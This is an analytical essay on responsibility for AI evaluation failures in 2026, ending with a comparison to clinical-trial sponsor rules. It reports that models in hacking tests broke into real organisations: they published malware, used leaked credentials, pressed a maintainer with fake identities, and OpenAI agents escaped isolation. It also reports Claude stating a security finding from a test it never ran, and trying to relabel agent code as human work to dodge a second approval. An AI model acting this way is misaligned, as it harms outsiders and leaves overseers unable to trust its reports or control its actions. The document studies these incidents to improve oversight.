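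Developers do not repeat every test when something changes. In 2025, OpenAI decided not to rerun its safety evaluations on a version of GPT-5 that used extra computing power to work in parallel, because it considered the ordinary version's results a strong proxy. This was a reasonable way to save time, since the underlying model was the same. But extra computing power can make a model more capable, so it would have been riskier if the ordinary version had scored just below a dangerous-capability threshold.

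None of these organisations named the person who made the mistake. They usually gave a technical cause when they had repaired a test, but explained less when they had only replaced a wrong number. In each case, the organisation found the fault in its own work. Outsiders can find faults too, as METR did when it discovered the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey, but they need access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

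### Tracing an error one step at a time

Someone who suspects a wrong result should save the records of the evaluation before changing anything, because they can show whether a test was run. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an example from the company's internal use of its models. While helping an employee look for bugs in a new system for storing credentials, Claude reported a security problem as fact. When the employee asked whether there was any proof, Claude checked the test session and found no activity, because it had never run the test. Without the log, engineers might have spent days looking for a flaw that nobody had observed.

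Investigators also have to check that the logs are genuine. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined in its August 2026 investigation were not genuine. If a copy of the logs is stored where the agents can't alter it, investigators can compare the two.

The next step is to run the same version several times. If the same wrong score keeps appearing, the cause is probably in the code, the tasks or the instructions. If the score varies more than chance would explain, something outside the saved version may be affecting it. In Anthropic's training test, the cause was the processor. Rerunning the code could have revealed the variation, but tracing it to the processor would have required a record of the hardware.

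Investigators can then change one component at a time. If they change two together, they can't tell which one affected the result. In January 2026, METR re-estimated models' time horizons using a larger set of tasks and new software for running them (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 percent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. METR was improving its method, not tracing a fault, but the old and new estimates alone don't show how much each change contributed.

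In July, Anthropic largely accepted its models' written explanation for attacking real systems, which was that they believed the systems were simulated. It later tested this explanation by restarting the models from chosen points in the saved transcripts and editing the evidence they saw, one change at a time. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, so its stated belief was a poor explanation of its behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements.

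Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no definitive one. It found that adding more alignment training reduced such reasoning on a separate test. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce a fault without knowing its cause, though it will be less sure that the fault won't return.

### Separating the agent from the harness

Suppose Tern, the invented evaluator, tests another model's hacking skills and gets a success rate of 22 percent, far lower than its staff expected. An evaluator agent launched the runs, restarted any that crashed and decided when to end each attempt. The staff suspect that the agent ended attempts too early. They also discover that the harness cuts off long tool outputs, so the tested model may not have seen information it needed.

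An engineer repairs the harness. Tern then tests the old and repaired versions, making 200 attempts on each with the agent and another 200 on each with a human operator.

| Operator | Old harness | Repaired harness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator agent | 22 percent | 61 percent |
| Person | 24 percent | 63 percent |

The harness was the main cause of the wrong result. Repairing it raises the success rate by 39 points whether the agent or a person runs the evaluation, while replacing the agent with a person raises the rate by 2 points with either harness. If the attempts are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 33 to 45 points for repairing the harness and about −4 to 8 points for replacing the agent, so the difference between the agent and the person could easily be chance.

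Tern needed all four combinations to find this out. If it had repaired the harness and replaced the agent at the same time, it would have seen only a rise from 22 to 63 percent. A manager who already distrusted agents might have concluded that people should operate the tests, and Tern would have paid for human operators who made little difference.

If the person had instead achieved 60 percent with the old harness, by noticing the missing output and finding another way to show it to the model, then either repairing the harness or replacing the agent would have fixed most of the problem. Dividing the 39 points between the harness and the agent would make little sense, because the low score required both a faulty harness and an operator that didn't notice the fault.

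Even the clear result in the table does not settle who should answer for the harness. Suppose a different agent wrote it in March, an engineer approved it after a ten-minute review, and a manager had decided that one approval was enough. Tern's experiment compared two operators and two versions of the harness, but it did not test the engineer's review or the manager's rule.

To find out what caused the error, Tern could give the agent the original instructions ten more times and see how often it made the same mistake. If it nearly always did, the instructions might be the problem. Tern could also show the code to ten other engineers for ten minutes each. If nine of them approved it, blaming the engineer on duty would achieve little, and the manager would have to explain why ten minutes and one approval were enough. These experiments could show what caused the error and what might have prevented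 it, but not who must answer for the score. That depends on what the engineer, the manager and Tern as a company each had a duty to check.

Tern would also need a reliable record of who wrote the code, and an agent can make that record wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude tried to relabel an agent's code change as a person's work. The change needed two human approvals because an agent had written it, and the new label would have reduced that to one. Claude was following a note it had saved in its memory during earlier work. A permission check stopped the attempt. If it had succeeded, anyone who later traced a fault to the change would have found the wrong author.

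### Eleven months without logs

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped someone trying to build a known type of weapon.

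The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning about a suspicious conversation. The raw transcripts still existed, but there was no list of the ones the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic had to reconstruct that list by having Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those eleven months.

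Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

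That conclusion is plausible, but the sample of red-teaming transcripts was small. Finding no misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts is still consistent with about 35 of the 378 being harmful. Reading all of them at five minutes each would have taken about 32 hours. Misuse would also have been easiest to hide in these transcripts, since a dangerous question looks normal in a red-teaming exercise. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

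Anthropic's search also depended on what Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous. Reading the flagged transcripts reveals false alarms, but not how many dangerous conversations the model missed. Working logs from the time would have provided a second list to compare with Sonnet 5's. They would also have allowed Anthropic to respond while a contractor still had access, instead of finding harmful conversations months later.

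The gap also made an earlier conclusion wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August it revised the February rating up to low and concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and pointed out that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely instead of describing it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them.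 It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report without doing so.

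## How blame was divided when evaluations harmed outsiders

In 2026, AI models taking part in cybersecurity evaluations attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The tested models, not evaluator agents, caused this harm. An evaluator agent later missed some of Anthropic's transcripts, but that only delayed the discovery of an attack.

In these cases, responsibility was divided among people who often worked for different organisations. Before each attack, they had built the test environment, decided what the model could reach, written its instructions, and either arranged for someone to watch the run or failed to. Evaluator agents are starting to do the same jobs, and it will be harder to work out who answers for an agent's decisions if nobody can settle who answered for the decisions these people made.

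### Four incidents at one contractor

Irregular built the evaluations in which all four of Anthropic's incidents happened. Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. In one of those runs, the model deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system. The early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

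Both firms could have prevented this. Irregular chose the fictional company's name, and its background check missed the real domain. Anthropic told the models they were offline without checking, and its instructions did not put any systems off limits. Neither firm monitored the runs live, although each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Someone at either firm could have found the connection in a minute by trying to load an outside web page from the test machine.

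Anthropic's own software also failed in the fourth incident. Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the command did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. It should not have attacked anyone, but Anthropic's mistake had kept it in the test.

### Three accounts of the same failure

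On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been misinformed. It listed checks that both firms could have made, and took responsibility for the fixes without working out which firm had caused which mistake. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it had identified by then, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

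Irregular attributed the matching company name to "human oversight", but wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available" without saying who made it available. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day. If Irregular could close the connection within a day, it probably controlled the setting. That doesn't settle what Anthropic had asked for, and neither firm's account of the incidents explains what they had told each other about internet access.

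Irregular also argued that the attack on the company with the matching name revealed little about any particular model, because the company's website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a reasonable point about what models can do, but it doesn't explain why some of them attacked the site. By Irregular's own account, the instructions gave the addresses of the intended target inside the simulation, and incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If so many runs ended without an attack, the faulty setup can't be the whole explanation.

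The incidents all involved an open internet connection, but only the one involving Opus 4.7 began with the matching company name, so the name does not explain most of what happened. Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic described a different scenario in each of its first three incidents and another challenge in the fourth.

Anthropic's view of its models changed over the following weeks. On August 31, it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. On September 9, its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identified these problems as biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, in which they pursued their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted having relied so heavily in July on the models' own explanations.

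The September account added a second failure, but Anthropic still regarded the configuration error as the "proximate cause" and thought none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. Irregular shares the blame for the configuration error, but Anthropic alone trained the models, so the revision made Anthropic look worse. That is a reason to trust the September account more than the July one.

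### What the resampling experiments changed

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which Anthropic edited the evidence in saved transcripts and replayed parts of them. If a model attacked real systems only because people had told it the systems were simulated, evidence that they are real should stop it, and most of the blame would fall on the people who misinformed it. If it attacks anyway, the false information is a much weaker excuse.

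Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, with and without evidence that the system was real. The evidence raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model continued to act outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time in both cases.

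The model could also recognise the evidence when it saw it out of context. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in only 1 percent of its actions.

These results count against the model, but they don't clear the people who set up the test. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when placed three turns earlier. Clear limits at the start would therefore have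 been worth including, but the model might not have kept to them throughout a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

The experiments with Opus 4.7 gave reason to shift some of the blame back to whoever wrote the instructions. The model had already recognised the company as real, so further evidence of this made almost no difference. It engaged with the company's systems in 69 percent of replays without the evidence and 67 percent with it. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those replays the model read without changing anything. An explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero, so whoever wrote them could have prevented the attack with a sentence. Opus 4.7 still should have asked whether it had permission. When researchers pressed it on who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

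The research model's behaviour was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had identified a company as real, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays, so it may have backed off the first time by chance.

The problem began when the test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty, and the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. So the model tended to press on, but the test's designers had also given it an impossible task with no approved way to stop.

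One limit of the method is that a replay begins in the middle of a run, so the model may continue bad behaviour already established earlier in the transcript. Another is that evaluator agents produced part of the evidence against the tested models. In the longer replays, a Claude model simulated the responses of the computers under attack, and an AI grader decided whether the tested model had repeated the harmful action. Anthropic's staff could not check every grade, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. This seems right, since a consistently overstrict grader would inflate all of Opus 4.7's figures but could hardly produce a fall from 69 percent to zero.

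### From the model back to its makers

Blame placed on a model passes to the people who trained it, and in this case Anthropic described the training decision it now thinks was wrong. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some early training exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries, such as giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. The second left these out, partly because staff suspected they made the model lazy.

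The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

A later experiment supports the view that Mythos 5 was unusual. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, but the models can still be compared because all three faced the same kind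 of situation.

Blaming the employees who chose the second version would be harsh, given the weak evidence they had. But they still made a choice, and Anthropic can explain it and make it differently next time. The company has since expanded its boundary training and added test scenarios based on these incidents. It has also installed monitors that halt a run when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

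Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is also expanding its manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It wants to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain after the first check.

### Four companies, one contractor

Irregular was also testing models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and those models broke into real systems as well. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of such incidents. OpenAI also cited a misconfigured test environment, but attributed it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, much as Anthropic had. Meta's wording places all the responsibility on Irregular, although Meta had chosen the contractor and could have checked the connection itself.

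Google's case was the last to come out. Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, but Willison notes that it didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that a company was real. That is encouraging, but a model that stopped only 37 percent of the time would still stop all three times in about one case in twenty. Whether an outsider deserves to hear about a break-in also shouldn't depend on how it ended.

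Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one badly configured environment suggests a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers losing control of four models would suggest a problem with the models. Irregular told the affected developers in late July that their models had breached systems. The public learned of it through separate announcements over seven weeks, so for much of that time a single supplier's fault looked like several unrelated faults.

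Irregular could have said sooner whether any other clients were affected. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company declined to answer that question in early August because its investigation was continuing. Irregular later explained that it had waited to publish its own report until after its customers' announcements. A contractor has good reason to respect its customers' confidentiality, but this arrangement lets the developer least willing to disclose decide when the public learns how many developers a shared fault affected.

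Anthropic became more forthcoming over time. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had acted improperly on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. The company considered these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The New York Times, which Willison quotes, then reported that Claude agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, none of which was processed.

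### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The incident involved no contractor and no misunderstanding about internet access. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

The models exploited a flaw in software from an outside supplier, which OpenAI then worked with on security fixes. They also used a computing service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal's technology chief stressed that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. Better security at any of these companies might have slowed the attack, but only OpenAI had set the models a hacking task and switched off their safeguards, so it was right to accept responsibility for the attack.

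The independent investigation could not determine how well OpenAI had met its responsibilities. METR (2026) examined the models' behaviour and found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated were involved. The AI safety group Redwood Research also published the assessment. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or the company's planned fixes.

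METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or whether its repairs were good enough, which are the questions that matter most for dividing blame. A company that asks for an investigation of its models is being more open than the law usually requires, but if it also decides the scope, the investigation may not examine its managers' decisions.

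OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model reaches the internet when it shouldn't. Its chief strategy officer said in October that the change came after another breach, which involved Medicare. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package repository, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. Some of this activity seems to have happened during training rather than evaluation, so a rule that covered only evaluations would have missed it.

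### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, because it wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions like those a capable attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

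AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute also halted related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It disclosed the incident a week later.

In its report, AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits.

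The results also suggest that the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, although the faulty prompts may not have affected all the models equally. The prompts can't explain all of the unsanctioned behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

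Anthropic's response changed here too. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for "a broader conversation" about testing agents safely and promised an investigation. By August 31, it was attributing this incident, like those at Irregular, to a failure of operational security and the two alignment problems. In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned during the incident that the website it was using was probably real, but apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the test.

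AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. Staff must justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The maker of a conventional machine can do this because it designed the behaviour, and the operator can by following the manual. But a learning machine develops behaviour that neither chose or could foresee. If blame requires control, Matthias concluded, then neither the maker nor the operator deserves blame, and society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will answer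 for some of the harm they cause.

Parts of the 2026 cases fit this description. AISI had not anticipated how far the agents would go. Anthropic never found a definitive cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Nobody at either organisation wanted a model to deceive a software developer or wrote code telling it to.

The usual reply is that people made the choices that let the machine do harm. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on how people decide to design and use a technology, not on how complex it is. Someone who leaves a gate open has a weak defence if they say they couldn't predict whom the dog would bite. Similarly, an evaluator can know that a model with a hacking task, no safeguards and an open internet connection might attack something real, even without foreseeing the particular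 attack.

This reply works well for the Irregular incidents, where the two firms controlled the connection and the instructions and could have checked both. It works even better for AISI, which knew that the connection was open. The Hugging Face case is harder because OpenAI tried to isolate its models and they escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI's engineers simply for not knowing about it. But the attack lasted about five days, long enough for someone monitoring the models to intervene, and OpenAI decided how closely to monitor them.

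Matthias's argument is strongest for the training of Mythos 5. The staff who chose the more usable version had test results that looked normal and could not have predicted what the model would do months later in a badly configured exercise, so they may deserve little blame. But his argument concerns blame, and a company can owe victims an explanation, a repair and a warning even if no employee was at fault. Anthropic has explained the decision and changed its training without having to show that anyone was negligent.

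In most of these cases, blame was hard to divide because several people each had some control. Irregular could have isolated the machines, and Anthropic could have checked that they were isolated before telling the models they were offline. Each could point to the other's omission. The political scientist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this "the problem of many hands". It needs a different remedy from Matthias's gap. Before the next test, the two firms can agree in writing which of them checks the connection, so it is clear who failed if nobody does.

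Evaluator agents could make Johnson's reply less convincing, because it relies on people having chosen the setup, the access and the monitoring. Suppose one agent had configured Irregular's machines, a second had written the instructions and a third had decided which alerts a person should see. The firms would still have chosen to delegate this work, but that decision is much further removed from the harm than leaving a connection open, and it might have been sensible. AISI's new rule on internet access would help, because if a person has to justify the access before a run begins, investigators will have a human decision to examine even when an agent configures the network.

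## The clinical trial rule: sponsors may delegate the work but still answer for it

Drug companies have long relied on others to test their products. A clinical trial's sponsor is the company or institution that takes responsibility for it. The sponsor often hires a firm called a contract research organisation to carry out some or all of the trial, while investigators, usually doctors, run it at each hospital or clinic. The sponsor typically wants to sell the medicine and the contractor wants to be hired again, so patients need some assurance that the results are sound. AI developers that hand evaluation work to outside firms and AI agents are in much the same position as sponsors.

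### Who keeps the duty when the work moves

Regulators and drug companies agree on a common standard for trials through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Most of the latest version, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union in July 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as final guidance that September, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026).

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) allows a sponsor to transfer any or all of its activities to a contractor. The sponsor keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them, including the safety of participants and the reliability of the data. It has to check that the contractor is suitable and oversee the important work, even when the contractor passes it to a subcontractor. The contractor should report incidents that might affect safety or the results.

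In the United States, by contrast, section 312.52 of the federal drug regulations lets a sponsor transfer the responsibility as well as the work. A contractor that fails to meet the duties it has taken over then faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor. The transfer must be in writing, and any duty that the document leaves out stays with the sponsor. The application to the FDA to begin a trial must identify the contractor and the duties transferred to it. The application also gives the name and title of the person responsible for monitoring the trial, and the sponsor signs it.

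European law is closer to the ICH standard. Under Article 71 of Regulation 536/2014, a sponsor may delegate any or all of its tasks by written contract, "without prejudice to the responsibility of the sponsor". Article 75 does not change the civil or criminal liability of the sponsor, the investigator or anyone to whom the sponsor has delegated work, so a contractor can still be sued or prosecuted.

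Suppose a sponsor hires a contractor to monitor a trial, and their contract does not assign anyone to check the statistical software. The contractor monitors carelessly, and nobody notices a fault in the software. The sponsor answers for the software under all three rules. Under the ICH and European rules, it also answers for the careless monitoring. In the United States, the FDA could act against the contractor, and the sponsor could argue that monitoring was no longer its duty. The FDA's adoption of E6(R3) weakens that argument only a little, because FDA guidance, unlike section 312.52, is not binding.

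All three rules settle in advance who is responsible for a task that nobody mentioned. The European rule also makes all joint sponsors responsible for any duty that their contract does not assign. A rule like this would have been useful after the incidents at Irregular, where the contractor and the developer could each blame the other for not checking the internet connection.

### A signature before the work starts

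In American trials of new drugs, the sponsor must also obtain a signed Form FDA 1572 from each investigator before that investigator can take part. By signing, the investigator promises to follow the protocol (the written plan of the trial), to report harmful effects and to "personally conduct or supervise" the work. The form also lists the laboratories, the ethics board and the junior investigators who will help.

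The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2010) advises investigators to sign only when they know enough about the trial to understand what they are promising, which usually means having read the protocol. It also warns that a wilfully false statement is a crime. If an investigator repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information, the FDA can bar that person from trials that support drug applications and then re-examine every application that contains their data.

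The manager at Tern, the invented evaluator, signed only when the report was finished, with no time left to check the grading program. Someone who signs before the work starts promises to supervise it, and can refuse to sign if the schedule makes supervision impossible. An evaluator could use a similar form for each evaluation. The signer would name the agents and their versions, confirm that they had read the plan, and promise to have people check the agents' important work.

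The investigator also limits what the sponsor can do. Under E6(R3), a sponsor may suggest a contractor to help an investigator, but the investigator decides whether to accept it. The sponsor should not change data that an investigator entered unless the change is justified and the investigator agreed to it in advance. The sponsor also should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then change them without detection. An AI developer that runs its own evaluation often controls the tested model, the harness and the only copy of the transcripts.

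### How a sponsor checks work it did not do

A trial's protocol sets out its questions and methods, and an ethics committee must approve it before anyone takes part. The sponsor also writes a statistical analysis plan and decides in advance which participants it may exclude. Once researchers have learned who received which treatment, they should depart from the plan only in exceptional circumstances and must report any departure. An evaluator agent that ran a test ten times and reported the lowest score would violate such a plan, and nobody would have to prove that it had meant to mislead.

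During the trial, monitors compare the reported data with the original records, often using samples. They must not be involved in running the trial at the site they monitor. Other staff analyse data from all the sites together, looking for missing values, outliers and results that vary suspiciously little. The sponsor may also set limits in advance. If the trial exceeds one, the sponsor has to consider whether something is wrong with the trial as a whole. An AI evaluator could set a similar limit on the share of attempts that crash or time out. If the limit were 5 percent and 30 percent of attempts failed this way, someone would have to find out why before anyone used the score.

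An audit trail records who entered or changed each piece of data, when, and, where applicable, why. A correction must not hide the original entry and must identify "the person or computerised system" that made it, so an agent's changes would appear under the agent's own name. The sponsor must also make sure that nobody disables the logs. Under a rule like this, the eleven months that Anthropic's contractor platforms went without classifier logs would have been a violation, whether or not anyone had misused the models.

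The sponsor may appoint an independent data monitoring committee, which reviews safety and results during the trial and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. The committee needs members with relevant expertise, written procedures and a way of managing conflicts of interest. The sponsor makes the final decision, so the committee's formal power is no greater than that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The main difference is that the committee is independent of the sponsor.

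Finally, FDA officials can inspect and copy a sponsor's records, and E6(R3) extends inspections to contractors' premises. Regulators can request a sponsor's internal audit reports when they suspect serious violations, but they do not routinely do so, because auditors might write less candidly if they expected a regulator to read them. AI developers could treat their blameless postmortems similarly, keeping most of them private but opening them to an investigator after a serious incident.

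### GVK Biosciences

Two failures at contractors show how well these arrangements work. In 2014, French inspectors visited the Hyderabad clinic of GVK Biosciences, an Indian firm that ran bioequivalence studies for drug companies. These studies check whether a generic medicine delivers as much of the drug to the body as the original does. The inspectors found irregularities in all nine trials they examined, according to Medical Xpress' *EU suspends sale of 700 generic drugs made in India* (2015).

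The European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences* reports that GVK's staff had manipulated electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, for at least five years. In a statement quoted in domain-b's *EU regulators disapprove GVK Bio's clinical trials* (2014), GVK pointed out that the agency's committee had accepted that these recordings might have no direct relevance to the quality of the drug testing. But the employees involved had also done other critical work, and the committee could no longer be sure of it.

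The committee's reasoning applies fairly well to agents. If an evaluator agent invents one minor record, investigators have reason to doubt everything else it produced. That doubt could extend to other evaluations if copies of the same version worked on them. But investigators can at least rerun an agent under the same conditions to see how often it invents records, which nobody could do with GVK's employees.

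The European Medicines Agency found enough data from other sources to keep around 300 forms and strengths of medicines on the market, and recommended suspending around 700 others. After some companies asked it to reconsider, the agency removed one medicine from the suspension list. The European Commission made the recommendation binding in July 2015, and member states had until August 20 to suspend sales. Germany had already acted in December 2014, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

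The agency found no evidence that any of the medicines had harmed patients or failed to work. National authorities could keep a medicine available if patients had no adequate alternative, in which case its owner had 12 months to submit new data. GVK expected the drug companies to repeat the studies within 12 to 15 months and was willing to redo studies at another of its sites. Padma (2015), in *EC bans 700 Indian generics; $1B-plus in export losses estimated*, reported that the ban could cost India's generics industry more than $1 billion.

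### Synapse Labs

A similar case began in July 2023, when the Spanish medicines agency asked for a European review of Synapse Labs, a contract research organisation in Pune. Inspectors had found irregular data, inadequate documentation and weaknesses in the computer systems that managed the data. The review covered more than 400 medicines. In December the European Medicines Agency reported in *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* that only around 35 had enough other evidence to stay on the market or continue towards approval, and it recommended suspending or refusing the rest.

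Some companies asked for a re-examination, which spared one more medicine from suspension. The Commission issued its binding decision on May 24, 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024). Companies could get a suspension lifted only by providing new bioequivalence data. National authorities could postpone the suspension of a critical medicine for up to two years, but its owner had to submit the data within one year.

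The FDA reached the same view of the laboratory. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), dated June 18, states that Synapse's studies "must be repeated". In a letter to Synapse, the FDA cited evidence of falsified data and rejected the company's explanation for the anomalies. Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse's Clinical Trials 'Unacceptable'* reports that the FDA also downgraded several products to a "BX" rating. A drug with this rating remains approved and doctors can still prescribe it, but the FDA does not recommend that pharmacists automatically substitute it for the brand-name drug. Generic drugs normally get much of their business from this substitution.

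### Who paid, and who found the fraud

In both cases the drug companies lost sales and had to provide new evidence, even if the contractor had deceived them. Whether they could claim repayment from the laboratory depended on their contracts with it. The American rule lets responsibility pass to the contractor, but this didn't leave the American companies any better off, because they still needed sound data to support their products, whoever had the duty to produce it.

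When regulators could not trust a study, they disregarded it and the company had to start again. They did not have to show that the medicines were dangerous. Under the same rule, an AI developer whose hacking test was faulty would have no evidence about the model's hacking skills, and could not rely on a low score from that test while it investigated the fault.

Around 30 percent of the products in the GVK review survived because other data supported them, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the Synapse review. A developer can protect itself in the same way by getting results from two evaluators that share neither a harness nor a grading program. If one set of results proves worthless, the other may still support the decision.

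The drug companies were responsible for overseeing GVK, but the manipulation continued for at least five years until government inspectors discovered it. Being responsible gave the companies a reason to look for problems, but evidently the reason was too weak, or they lacked the skill or access to find any. A sponsor also sees mainly its own studies, whereas a regulator can compare studies from many companies. The FDA's concerns about Synapse arose when it analysed data from several applications. The four AI companies that used Irregular had no equivalent of a regulator to compare its work across them.

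### When AI does part of the trial work

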